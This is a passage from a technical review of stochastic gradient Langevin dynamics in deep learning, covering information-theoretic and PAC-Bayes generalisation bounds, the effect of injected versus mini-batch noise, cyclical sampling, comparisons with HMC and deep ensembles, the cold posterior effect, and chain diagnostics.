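s · sqrt( (1/(2NT)) · ∫₀ᵗ e^(−λ(t−u)/2) · E‖∇L(w_u)‖² du )

Here L is the data loss alone, λ is the weight decay, and s is at most ½ for a loss between 0 and 1. The proof requires λ to equal T divided by the variance of the initial weights. If those weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, λ is 0.008 at the posterior temperature, and the influence of a gradient falls by a factor of e in 250 units of time, or 2,500 steps at η = 0.1. The bound therefore levels off, but at 5.6 if the gradients have length 1. The length of the full gradient would have to stay near 0.05 to lower the bound to 0.28.

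In *Generalization error bounds for noisy, iterative algorithms* (2018), Pensia, Jog and Loh based their bound on mutual information, which measures how much the final weights reveal about the dataset. They bounded it by the information in the whole training path, which they added up step by step using the largest possible gradient at each step. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (2019), Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues objected that this largest gradient is very large or infinite for a deep network.

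Negrea and colleagues instead hold out part of the data and use the rest to predict each mini-batch gradient. In the most useful version, they hold out a single example. If the batch does not contain it, the prediction is exact and the step adds nothing to the relative entropy. Otherwise the step adds η‖e‖²/(4T), where e is the prediction error. The relative entropy therefore depends on how much the gradients differ between examples, and a large gradient that all examples share adds nothing to it.

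In the running example with b = 128, a given example appears in about 256 of 100,000 batches. If its gradient differs from the average by a vector of length 1, the error e has length 1/128 and each appearance adds 0.076, for a total of 19.5. The bound on the gap is then 3.1, which is half the value in the last row of the table but still too large to be informative.

On image networks, the squared prediction errors in Negrea and colleagues' bound were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norms in Mou and colleagues' bound. Negrea and colleagues' bound also remained informative for many more passes through the data. It was tightest at small learning rates and high temperatures, where they warn that SGLD has difficulty reaching a low training error.

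*Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Exponential Family Langevin Dynamics* (Banerjee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound that uses gradient differences and also has the faster 1/N rate. In tests with convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding the bound to the training error gave a valid and informative limit on the test error, tighter than three earlier bounds.

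However, the theorem requires T ≥ 4ηΔ² in the notation used here, where Δ is the largest difference between two examples' gradients at the current weights. With η = 0.1 and Δ = 1, T must be at least 0.4, which is 20,000 times the posterior temperature. The noise added to each weight at each step is then 0.28, several times a typical initial weight of 0.05. If the condition holds, 100,000 steps on 50,000 examples give a gap of at most about 0.01, but no network could learn with that much noise. The condition is mild only when the gradients are nearly equal. At Δ = 0.01, T need only be twice the posterior temperature.

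Banerjee and colleagues also trained on 10,000 MNIST images with up to 60% of the labels randomised. Every network eventually reached almost zero training error, so the injected noise was too weak to prevent memorisation. The gap between training and test error grew with the share of random labels, and the bound rose with it because the gradients of mislabelled examples differ more from one another.

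### A bound that depends on temperature

Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, removed both the gradients and the running time from the bound. Their main result concerns the Langevin diffusion with full gradients. As in the convergence theorem of Tsipory and colleagues, the weight decay matches the initial distribution p₀, so the Gibbs density is

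π = p₀ · exp(−L/T) / Z

where L is the data loss and Z makes the total probability one. With KL for relative entropy as before, write p_t for the distribution of the weights at time t and E_t for an average over it. The formula for π gives

KL(p_t‖p₀) = KL(p_t‖π) − E_t[L]/T − log Z

At time 0 the left side is zero, so KL(p₀‖π) = E₀[L]/T + log Z. By the second-law argument described earlier, KL(p_t‖π) never increases, so

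KL(p_t‖p₀) ≤ (E₀[L] − E_t[L]) / T

The distribution can move away from its random start by at most the fall in training loss divided by the temperature. The number of weights has dropped out, as has the constant Z, which is usually impossible to compute. A standard PAC-Bayes theorem then gives nearly the same limit on the gap that Tsipory and colleagues cite, here for the average over runs:

sqrt( (L₀/T + log(1/δ)) / (2N) )

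As before, L₀ is the average initial loss and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The test error can use a different loss from the training loss, as long as its values lie between 0 and 1.

At the posterior temperature, T = 1/N, the number of examples cancels from the main term of the bound, leaving sqrt(L₀/2). More data therefore doesn't reduce this term if the temperature falls in proportion. For a two-class problem with an initial loss L₀ of 0.69, the term is 0.59. For a ten-class problem with an initial loss of 2.3, it is 1.07, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 with two classes requires about 35 times the posterior temperature.

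The bound is still much tighter than some earlier ones that also stay finite in long runs. Harel and colleagues list two, which contain the factors exp(4C/T) and exp(8C/T), where C bounds the loss. With C = 1 and T = 1/50,000, the smaller factor is exp(200,000).

Training without injected noise needs a different argument, because stochastic gradient descent has no randomness left once the starting weights and the batches are fixed. Runs on two datasets then end at two separate points, and the relative entropy between their output distributions is infinite. Neu and others (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, added imaginary Gaussian noise in the proof and separately bounded its effect on the loss. Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations*, point out that this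 bound can worsen with training time and the number of weights, and that applying the bound of Harel and colleagues to other algorithms requires a long-run distribution, which may not exist or may have no usable formula.

Dupuis and colleagues propose a method for any algorithm whose next state depends only on the current one and whose update rule stays the same. They compare each step with a step of a reference chain that uses no data. The data push the distribution of the weights away from the reference chain's long-run distribution, and the reference chain's tendency to forget its start counteracts this. If it forgets at rate γ, the gap is at most of order

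sqrt( (1/N) · ∫₀ᵗ e^(−γ(t−u)) · Δ_u du )

plus a small term for the failure probability. Here Δ_u measures how different the two kinds of step are at time u.

The proof places the steps at random times, with an average of t steps by time t, so that calculus can be used on a discrete algorithm. It therefore bounds the gap averaged over nearby step counts. Around step 100,000, the spread is about 316 steps, so the averaging matters little. The method covers both SGD and SGLD, but the bound is useful only if the reference chain loses its dependence on earlier states quickly while taking steps similar to those of the real algorithm. These requirements conflict, because a chain that doesn't use the data can't closely match the training steps.

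### What happened to the test error

Harel and colleagues also measured training and test error over a range of temperatures. They split the ten classes of each dataset into two groups of five and trained a network with four hidden layers for 60 passes through the data. The table lists their temperatures converted to multiples of 1/N.

| Temperature ÷ posterior temperature | MNIST: training error | MNIST: test error | MNIST: bound on gap | Fashion-MNIST: training error | Fashion-MNIST: test error | Fashion-MNIST: bound on gap |
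|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 10.7% | 11.6% | 10.5 points | 10.0% | 10.9% | 11.7 points |
| 6.7 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 23.4 | 7.7% | 8.0% | 26.1 |
| 2.5 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 38.1 | 6.4% | 7.2% | 42.7 |
| 1.4 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 50.4 | 5.7% | 6.9% | 56.5 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 60.3 | 5.3% | 6.8% | 67.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 2.6% | 85.3 | 4.3% | 6.7% | 95.4 |
| 0 (no noise) | 0.0% | 2.3% | none | 2.5% | 6.8% | none |

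On Fashion-MNIST, noise at the posterior temperature cut the gap between training and test error from 4.3 points to 1.5, but only by raising the training error. The test error did not change. On MNIST, the same noise halved the gap and raised the test error from 2.3% to 2.8%. At the highest temperature, the test error on MNIST was about five times its value without noise.

The bound is also far from the measured gap, about 50 times too large at the posterior temperature on both datasets. Adding the bound to the training error gives a guaranteed test error that is lowest at the highest temperature, about 21% on MNIST, so choosing the temperature by this guarantee would mean picking the worst network in the table. Strictly, the theorem does not cover these runs, because they used finite steps.

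On a third dataset, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the test error stayed between 3.4% and 3.7% at temperatures from half to 2.5 times the posterior temperature, while the training error rose with the noise. The result most favourable to added noise came from an artificial task in which the label depends on whether three particular bits of a 70-bit input have an even or odd sum. Networks overfitted at temperatures of 1/N² or below and generalised better between 1/(12N) and 1/(1.5N).

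In these comparisons, the runs without noise also have no weight decay, because the theory makes weight decay proportional to temperature. Harel and colleagues found that the weight decay had little effect over practical training times. However, for a layer with 256 inputs and a common ReLU initialisation, their formula gives a weight decay of about 0.002 at the posterior temperature, four times a usual training value. A run with this weight decay and no noise would show whether the noise or the weight decay prevented overfitting in the parity task.

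Linear regression gives a clean example of noise hurting. Harel and colleagues calculate the expected losses for d weights and random Gaussian inputs. Apart from small effects of weight decay, injected noise adds the usual dT/2 to the training loss and

(dT/2) · N/(N − d − 1)

to the loss on new data. With N = 50,000, d = 1,000 and T = 0.0001, the increases are 0.050 and 0.051. Noise makes the test loss worse here and even widens the gap slightly. The damage is small if T is well below 1/d, so a model with far fewer weights than examples can have a useful guarantee at little cost.

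Even when noise doesn't make predictions more accurate, it can keep the training error from being misleadingly low. On random labels for two classes, the error on new data is 50%. If a bound limits the gap between training and test error to 10.5 points, as it does for MNIST at the highest temperature, the average training error must be at least 39.5%, so a low training error can't give the false impression that the network has learned to predict the labels. Dziugaite and Roy similarly found earlier that enough noise kept Entropy-SGD from fitting random labels.

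### Flat minima and the shape of the noise

Linear regression has only one valley, so noise can only spread the weights around it. A neural network has many solutions, and noise might improve the test error by favouring better ones. The usual argument is that the loss on new data has nearly the same valleys as the training loss, slightly shifted. A shift of length r in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by ½hr², so the loss rises less in a flat valley than in a sharp one.

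How strongly noise favours flat valleys depends on its shape. Suppose the weights can slide along a valley whose walls become steeper at one end. If they fluctuate across the valley with variance V, the average loss is higher by ½hV, and the slope of this extra loss pushes them towards the flatter end. Injected noise alone gives V = T/h. Following the push along the valley leads to an effective penalty of

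(T/2) · Σ log hᵢ

where the sum runs over the directions across the valley. For mini-batch noise with C ≈ h, the earlier calculation gave V = η/(2b), and the penalty is

(η/(4b)) · Σ hᵢ

The penalty from injected noise grows only with the logarithm of the curvature, while the penalty from mini-batch noise is proportional to the curvature. Suppose that in each of 100 directions the curvature is 10 at one end and 1 at the other. At the posterior temperature for 50,000 examples, injected noise favours the flatter end by 0.0023 in mean loss. With learning rate η = 0.1 and batch size b = 128, mini-batch noise favours it by 0.18, or 76 times as much.

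Raising T 76-fold would match this, but the injected noise is isotropic, meaning it has the same strength in every direction. If the data tightly constrain 10,000 directions, the dT/2 rule implies that the data loss would rise by about 7.6, far above the 2.3 for random guessing. Using isotropic noise to find flat valleys in a large network therefore greatly increases the data loss.

Zhu, Wu and others (2019), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, made a related argument about escape from sharp valleys. Noise with covariance Σ raises the average loss in a valley by ½tr(HΣ), where H is the Hessian, so they used tr(HΣ) to measure how effectively noise drives the weights out of the valley. If 100 of 10 million directions have curvature 1 and the rest are flat, tr(HΣ) is 100,000 times larger for noise confined to those 100 directions than for isotropic noise with the same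 total variance. In their experiments, noise shaped like mini-batch noise led to flatter minima and better generalisation than isotropic noise.

Matching the total variance puts isotropic noise at a disadvantage, since nearly all of that noise goes into flat directions. Tuning the strength of each kind of noise separately would make the comparison fairer. The calculation above suggests that mini-batch noise would still have an advantage, though a smaller one.

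In *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, Wu, Hu and others (2020) tested whether the noise's exact distribution also matters. Mini-batch noise is a random combination of single-example gradients, with weights set by which examples enter the batch. Wu and colleagues replaced these weights with other random numbers, including Gaussian ones, and kept the noise's size and covariance. Gradient descent with the substitute noise generalised about as well as SGD, so the benefit doesn't depend on drawing batches as such, or on rare extreme gradient errors.

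The link between flatness and generalisation is open to objection, because lower curvature does not by itself show that a network has improved. In the earlier network with two weights, every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 computes the same function and so has the same test error, but the curvature across the curve is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Some of the movement towards flatter minima may only rebalance the weights in this way, so experiments should report test error.

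### Whether other regularisation can replace noise

By 2020 researchers disagreed about whether small batches really generalise better or whether earlier studies had tuned large-batch training badly. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tuned the hyperparameters separately for each batch size. Small and moderately large batches still beat very large ones on test data, even when both took the same number of updates and the very large batches reached a lower training loss. This is strong evidence that mini-batch noise improves generalisation under ordinary training recipes, because an optimisation failure can't explain the result.

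Geiping, Goldblum and others (2021) then trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with the full dataset in every gradient, in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. With longer training, gradient clipping and an explicit penalty, they matched a strong baseline trained with stochastic gradient descent, at an accuracy above 95%. The penalty was proportional to the average squared length of gradients computed on small batches. For random batches this average is

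‖∇L‖² + tr(C)/b

where C is now the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. Near a good fit, C is close to the Hessian, so a penalty of η/4 times this average includes (η/(4b))·tr(H). That is the same preference for flat valleys that mini-batch noise produced above, now without any noise.

The two results are compatible. Removing mini-batch noise from otherwise standard training lowers test accuracy, but adding a suitable penalty can restore it. Noise is therefore one cause of good generalisation, but not a necessary one, at least on CIFAR-10. Using small batches to produce it also saves computation. Both studies are several years old and used image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about large language models, which are often trained on most of their text only once. When examples do not repeat, the loss on each new batch is a loss on unseen data, so there is little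 generalisation gap for noise to close.

Neither study tested the noise that SGLD injects. The more direct evidence on that noise is mostly discouraging. This includes the 2025 results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and the replica exchange experiments, where the single noisy chain brought no measurable gain. The large gain that Leblanc and colleagues reported in 2026 came from a different method, in which noise does not accumulate in the weights.

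In 2026, Tsipory and colleagues wrote that noise in training, which comes mainly from mini-batches, often helps both optimisation and generalisation, but that convergence theory for large networks does not yet reflect this. Injected noise is more likely to narrow the gap between training and test error without lowering test error, unless the network would otherwise overfit badly.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

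This comparison also needs the noise-free control described for decaying noise. The control should be well tuned and use the same weight decay, data augmentation and batch size as the noisy version. Changing the batch size or learning rate also changes the mini-batch noise, so a study of injected noise should not change either without a matching control.

Experiments need a separate control for early stopping, because stopping sooner, like adding noise, keeps the training error from falling as far. If the best checkpoint of the noise-free run has the same test error as the noisy run, the noise has only replaced early stopping. Choosing the checkpoint and the temperature requires a validation set separate from the test data, since picking the best of seven temperatures on the test set would make noise look better than it is.

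A study that varies batch size cannot hold both the number of updates and the number of passes over the data fixed. With 50,000 examples, batches of 128 give about 390 updates per pass, while full-batch training gives one. If both runs make the same number of passes, the full-batch run gets too few updates. Matching the number of updates instead requires about 390 times as much gradient computation for the full-batch run. A study should report both comparisons, along with the training loss each run reached.

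Small differences in test error also take many runs to detect. At a test error of 7% on 10,000 images, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points. Testing both versions on the same images and comparing their answers image by image reduces this uncertainty, but results still vary between random seeds. Finally, if the noisy run averages the predictions of many saved networks, the baseline should average as many, because averaging alone can improve accuracy.

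## Sampling many networks for better predictions

Averaging the predictions of many sampled networks is usually more accurate than using a single network trained in the ordinary way. The gain depends mainly on how much the networks' predictions differ, and much less on how closely the samples match the posterior. Sampling the posterior more accurately can make predictions worse when new inputs differ from the training data.

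### From a chain to a prediction

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, then switch on the injected noise at the chosen temperature.
2. Discard the early samples, known as burn-in, until the loss has levelled off.
3. Save the weights at regular intervals.
4. For each new input x, run all n saved networks and average the probabilities they give to each answer y:

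p(y | x) ≈ (1/n)·Σ p(y | x, wᵢ)

In their MNIST experiments, Rajpal and colleagues made 200 passes through the data, saved the weights every 100 batches and discarded those from the first 100 passes. Saving more often adds little information because neighbouring samples are similar, and it adds computation because every saved network has to run for every prediction.

Averaging predictions helps when the networks disagree. Suppose one network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, but the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. If both networks had given 0.5, averaging would not have reduced the loss.

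Averaging a few very different networks can predict better than averaging many similar ones. If each network's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n networks has error variance v·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Averaging five networks with ρ = 0.5 leaves 60% of a single network's error variance, while averaging 1,000 networks with ρ = 0.9 leaves about 90%.

Three measures of quality are standard. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, regardless of confidence. The log-likelihood, the test loss with its sign reversed, heavily penalises confident mistakes. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. When Rajpal and colleagues ran plain SGLD, changing the prior from Gaussian to horseshoe cut the calibration error from 5.7% to 3.6%. Calibration alone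 is a poor target, because a model that always outputs the overall class frequencies is well calibrated but useless.

### Momentum with friction

SGLD moves along a long, narrow valley by a random walk, which is slow. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, gave the weights a velocity v, so that they keep moving in the same direction for a while. In the notation used here, their method (SGHMC) is

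v ← (1 − a)·v − η·g + sqrt(2aηT)·ξ

w ← w + v

The friction removes a fraction a of the velocity at every step, so 1 − a is the usual momentum coefficient. With a = 1, the method is SGLD.

Friction is needed to remove the energy that mini-batch noise keeps adding. Each noisy gradient changes the velocity by a random amount with variance η²C/b. Without friction, the energy builds up and the weights swing ever further from the minimum. Chen and colleagues proved that the target distribution is then no longer stationary. In a 15,000-step simulation of a quadratic bowl, the frictionless version diverged, while the version with friction stayed near the minimum.

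The balance between noise and friction sets the temperature. In a quadratic bowl, for small η and a, it is

T + ηC/(2ab)

This is the temperature of SGLD with step size η/a. Chen and colleagues correct for the second term by reducing the variance of the injected noise from 2aηT to 2aηT − η²C/b, using an estimate of C. The correction works only if the friction a is at least ηC/(2bT), since a variance can't be negative. With C = 1, b = 128, T = 1/50,000 and η = 0.0005, a must be at least about 0.1.

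Momentum helps less when mini-batch noise limits the step size. Without the correction, keeping the extra temperature fixed also fixes η/a, and in the bowl the chain's dependence on its starting point then decays at most twice as fast as with SGLD. The gain can be larger when finite steps cause most of the error, as in a test by Chen and colleagues on two strongly correlated Gaussian variables. SGHMC estimated the covariance more accurately than SGLD there, and its samples were much less correlated with one another.

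On MNIST, SGHMC reached a low test error sooner than SGLD. But on a set of one million film ratings, the typical prediction error was 0.841 for both samplers and 0.854 for stochastic gradient descent. SGHMC's momentum made no difference there, and averaging many samples may explain the whole gain over the single optimised model.

### Large steps to move, small steps to sample

Momentum does not carry a chain over high barriers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, instead raise the step size again and again during one run. With K steps divided into M cycles of length c = K/M (rounded up), the step size at step k is

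η_k = (η₀/2)·(1 + cos(π·((k − 1) mod c)/c))

The step size starts each cycle at η₀ and falls smoothly almost to zero. Early in the cycle, large steps without injected noise take the network to a new region. The method then turns the noise on late in the cycle and collects samples from that region.

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, for 200 passes in four cycles with η₀ = 0.5. The noise came on after 80% of each cycle for CIFAR-10 and after 94% for CIFAR-100. By then the step size had fallen to about 10% and 1% of its starting value. The test errors were:

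| Method | Networks averaged | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 1 | 5.17% | 22.98% |
| SGLD, one decay | 20 | 5.20% | 23.23% |
| SGHMC, one decay | 20 | 4.93% | 22.60% |
| Cycles with momentum, no injected noise | 4 | 4.39% | 20.81% |
| Cyclical SGLD | 12 | 4.29% | 20.55% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 12 | 4.27% | 20.50% |

Twenty SGLD samples from one region did no better than a single ordinary network. Snapshot ensembling, which uses the cycles without injected noise, gave most of the improvement. Adding noise and more samples lowered the error by another 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. A run that saved three networks per cycle without noise would show how much of this reduction comes from the noise. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, cyclical SGHMC had a slightly lower test loss than snapshot ensembling (0.888 against 0.894) and the same accuracy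 of 77.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the cycles reached different regions. On CIFAR-100, the 12 cyclical samples formed four clusters in weight space, while samples from the run with one decay formed a single cluster. On an artificial distribution with 25 separate peaks, four cyclical chains found all of them, while four SGLD chains found only four.

Sampling the posterior requires visiting several regions and giving each one the right weight. Zhang and colleagues describe a way to estimate the weights, but they also suggest making them equal, since their samples had similarly high likelihoods. Equal weights are sensible for an ensemble, but they may not match the posterior, because even a difference of 0.001 in mean loss has a huge effect on it, as shown earlier.

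The main results also used a temperature about 1/224 of the posterior's, as did the 2016 paper by Li and others. In the CIFAR-10 runs, if C = 1 and b = 128, mini-batch noise raised the temperature about 2,000 times as much as the injected noise did at the point when it was turned on. The cyclical results are therefore good evidence for averaging networks from several regions but weak evidence for posterior sampling.

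### A reference close to the true posterior

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to produce reference samples for checking samplers against the posterior. HMC, the hybrid Monte Carlo method mentioned earlier, gives the weights a random velocity and follows their frictionless motion before each accept-reject test.

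The main network was a ResNet-20 trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without data augmentation. Each sample took 70,248 gradient computations over the full dataset, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU processors. Three chains produced 720 samples after burn-in. The whole run used as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

Izmailov and colleagues used two measures to compare the reference predictions with those of each method that needs less computation. Agreement is the share of test images on which the method and the reference choose the same class. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, averaged over images, and is zero for identical predictions. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two.

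| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| One network trained with SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| 50 separately trained networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Cyclical SGHMC with preconditioning | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 |

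Cyclical SGHMC came closest to the reference. Plain SGLD was about as close as 50 separately trained networks, which are not designed to sample the posterior. SGLD was nearly as accurate as HMC, but the two methods predicted different classes for one image in twelve.

Izmailov and colleagues chose SGLD's settings for validation accuracy, which may have limited how faithfully it sampled the posterior. They used a step size of 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 80. If that step size multiplies the gradient of the summed loss, then η is about 0.04 and, with C = 1, mini-batch noise contributed roughly ten times the posterior temperature.

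On clean test data, HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB, a set of film reviews. But on CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other corruptions, HMC averaged 70.9% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for SGLD, 77.0% for the 50 networks and 71.0% for a single ordinary network.

Izmailov and colleagues suggest that each posterior sample fits the data worse than an ordinary network does, as expected at a fixed temperature. Averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on corrupted ones. Results from a small MNIST network support this explanation. On test images with strong added noise, accuracy was near 60% with ordinary training but only about 20% for single HMC samples. Sampling at a thousandth of the posterior temperature removed this difference. Good results on corrupted data can therefore indicate that a sampler is not sampling from the posterior.

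### Why colder posteriors often predict better

Wenzel and colleagues had already found that lowering the temperature could improve results on ordinary test data too. They ran the ResNet-20 sampler described earlier, with both of its precautions, at many temperatures. Each run made 1,500 passes through the training data and averaged the predictions of 27 networks. At the posterior temperature, the averaged predictions were about 88% accurate, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained with SGD. Accuracy and test loss improved markedly below a tenth of the posterior temperature, and even at a ten-thousandth of it, the averaged predictions beat the single network. For a text network on IMDB, the best range was roughly 0.01 to 0.2 times the posterior temperature.

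This improvement, called the cold posterior effect, is surprising under Bayesian theory. Sampling at a tenth of the posterior temperature is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and narrowing the prior to match. If the model and prior were right, that should make predictions worse on average. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the effect.

The cold posterior effect might come from sampler error, meaning that the samples do not follow the posterior at the temperature the user sets. Wenzel and colleagues found that a cold posterior was best at every batch size they tested on CIFAR-10, from 32 to 256. On small networks with artificial data, where the posterior temperature is optimal by construction, their sampler agreed with HMC and showed no cold posterior effect. The effect can also occur without sampler error. Other researchers have found it in Gaussian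 process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, when the model overestimates the noise in the data.

**Data augmentation.** Augmentation makes the right value of N unclear, as explained earlier, and counting only the original images may make the posterior too wide. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by rerunning the code of Wenzel and colleagues with augmentation on and off, and with two kinds of normalisation layer:

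| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at posterior temperature | Accuracy at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | On | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | On | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | Off | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | Off | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped with data augmentation and hurt without it. This is the clearest evidence for any of the explanations, because changing only the augmentation in the same code reversed the result.

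The IMDB network used no augmentation, so augmentation cannot explain the effect there. But that result is less certain, because Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at the posterior temperature, compared with the published 81%. When they used HMC at temperatures from 0.03 to 10 times the posterior's, accuracy and log-likelihood were best at the posterior temperature.

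Dataset builders often discard images on which human labellers disagree. If S labellers must all agree, the probability of the recorded label is the probability that one labeller would choose it, raised to the power S, so the data should get S times the usual weight. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, produced a cold posterior effect by curating data artificially, but found none in a real curated dataset. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect.

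**A poor prior.** Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 weights from their Gaussian prior and found that a typical draw put nearly all CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and in fully connected networks the effect grew with depth and width. Noci and colleagues varied the number of training examples while keeping the number of updates the same, because the prior matters more with fewer examples. They concluded that the results strongly linked the effect to the prior. However, Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC without augmentation beat ordinary training at every prior variance they tried.

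Noci and colleagues could produce the cold posterior effect with augmentation, artificial curation or a poor prior, each on its own, so they expect no single fix. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) connects these explanations by arguing that the effect always implies underfitting. This fits the earlier calculation that each direction the data constrain adds about T/2 to the training loss. Cooling reduces this added loss, whatever made the posterior too wide.

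If prediction is the only aim, it makes sense to tune the temperature on validation data, like any other hyperparameter. The results should include the chosen temperature, because the uncertainty estimates from a strongly cooled chain differ from those implied by the stated model and prior.

### Comparison with separately trained networks

The main competitor is the deep ensemble, which trains several networks from different random starts and averages their predictions. It needs no injected noise or choice of temperature, and its members can train in parallel.

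On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, SGLD was more accurate than an ensemble, with less training. Izmailov and colleagues ran each SGLD chain for 10,000 passes through the data and reached 89.3%, while their ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000 passes in total and reached 88.5%. An ensemble given the same amount of training as one SGLD chain would have 20 members and would probably be no more accurate than the one with 50. But SGLD averaged the predictions of 900 networks, so each prediction took 18 times as much computation as one from the 50-network ensemble. Few people would train this way in practice. With augmentation and the full training set, Wenzel and colleagues reached 92.2% with one ResNet-20 after 200 passes.

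Zhang and colleagues compared cyclical chains with ordinary noisy chains under such practical conditions. The ordinary chains trained without noise for the first 150 of 200 passes, so four of them resemble a deep ensemble with several samples per member. With 800 passes in total, four cyclical SGLD chains had almost the same test error on CIFAR-10 as four ordinary ones, 4.09% against 4.15%. On CIFAR-100 the cyclical chains had a moderately lower error, 19.37% against 20.29%.

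The cycles had a larger advantage with less computation. One cyclical chain of 200 passes had an error of 4.29% on CIFAR-10, while four ordinary chains of 100 passes each had 5.11%. The short chains may not have trained long enough, so this comparison favours the cycles. Cyclical sampling is most attractive when there is only enough computation for one full training run. When there is enough for several, a deep ensemble is simpler and is the baseline that a new sampler should outperform.

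Studies from 2025 and 2026 have not yet settled the comparison for large models. Rajpal and colleagues tested their sampler on MNIST in 2025, and Zambon and colleagues' 2026 sampler handled networks of up to about a million weights. *From Global to Local* reports that researchers have run samplers on language models with up to 100 million weights, but they did so to study the trained models rather than improve their predictions. Averaging 20 samples of a language model means storing 20 copies of the weights and doing 20 times the computation for every word, so predictions would have to improve a lot to justify it.

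### Checking a run

The loss trace is the first thing to check. If the chain starts from a trained network, the loss should rise towards the expected dT/2 and level off, though flat directions slow this down. A stronger test adds a second chain that starts from a higher loss, for example after a period at a higher temperature. If one trace rises and the other falls to the same level, the loss has probably reached equilibrium.

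Comparing several chains tests more than the loss. A standard measure, R̂, compares the spread between chains with the spread within them. For m long chains it is about

R̂ = 1 + ((m + 1)/m)·D/W

where D is the variance of the chain averages and W is the average variance within a chain. Values near 1 mean that the chains agree. With three chains, R̂ = 1.1 means that the chain averages differ by about 27% of the typical spread within a chain.

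R̂ is more useful for predicted probabilities than for weights. Reordering the hidden units of a layer changes the weights but not the network's function, so R̂ for the weights can be large even when two chains make identical predictions. In the HMC study, R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, but very large for some weights. Chains should also agree on the kind of inputs the model will receive in use. The HMC chains predicted the same class for 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 86% of corrupted ones.

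The effective sample size estimates how many independent samples a chain is worth:

n / (1 + 2·Σ (1 − s/n)·ρ_s)

where ρ_s is the correlation between samples s places apart. Take the earlier setting of η = 0.0005 with 390 steps per pass. In a direction with curvature 1, samples one pass apart have a correlation of about 0.82, so ten passes give about one independent sample. In a direction with curvature 0.01, it takes about 1,000 passes.

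The usual estimate of effective sample size can be high even when a chain is stuck in one region, because it measures correlations around the chain's own average. In a logistic regression test, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the average and variance from a separate HMC run, but this is rarely possible for a large network.

Chains can agree with one another because they are all sampling the same region. Suppose the posterior has two equally probable regions, and the predicted probability for a certain input is 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other. Three chains that start from the same trained network may all stay in the first region. Their R̂ is then close to 1 and their average prediction is 0.9, although the correct average is 0.55.

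Starting each chain from a separately trained network makes this less likely. To check whether two samples come from the same region, one can also measure the test error along the straight line between them, as Zhang and colleagues did. A smooth curve suggests the same region and a spike suggests different ones, although a curved path of low loss may still connect the two samples.

Even chains with independent starts can all miss the part of weight space that holds most of the posterior probability, because ordinary training may never find it. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own reference chains. Disagreement between chains shows that at least one has not converged, but chains may also agree because they have all missed the same region.

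## Sampling around one trained network

Localised SGLD starts from a trained network's weights, w0, and samples near them to measure how the loss rises around that solution. It isn't meant to cross between minima, so it avoids a problem with sampling the whole posterior, where a chain can always miss a distant region. Researchers use it mainly to study how networks change during training and what their different parts do.

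### The localised update

The method adds a pull back towards w0:

w ← w − η·(g + γT·(w − w0)) + sqrt(2ηT)·ξ

Here g is the mini-batch gradient of the data loss alone, because the localising term takes the place of the prior. With small steps, the chain samples a density proportional to

exp(−L(w)/T − (γ/2)·‖w − w0‖²)

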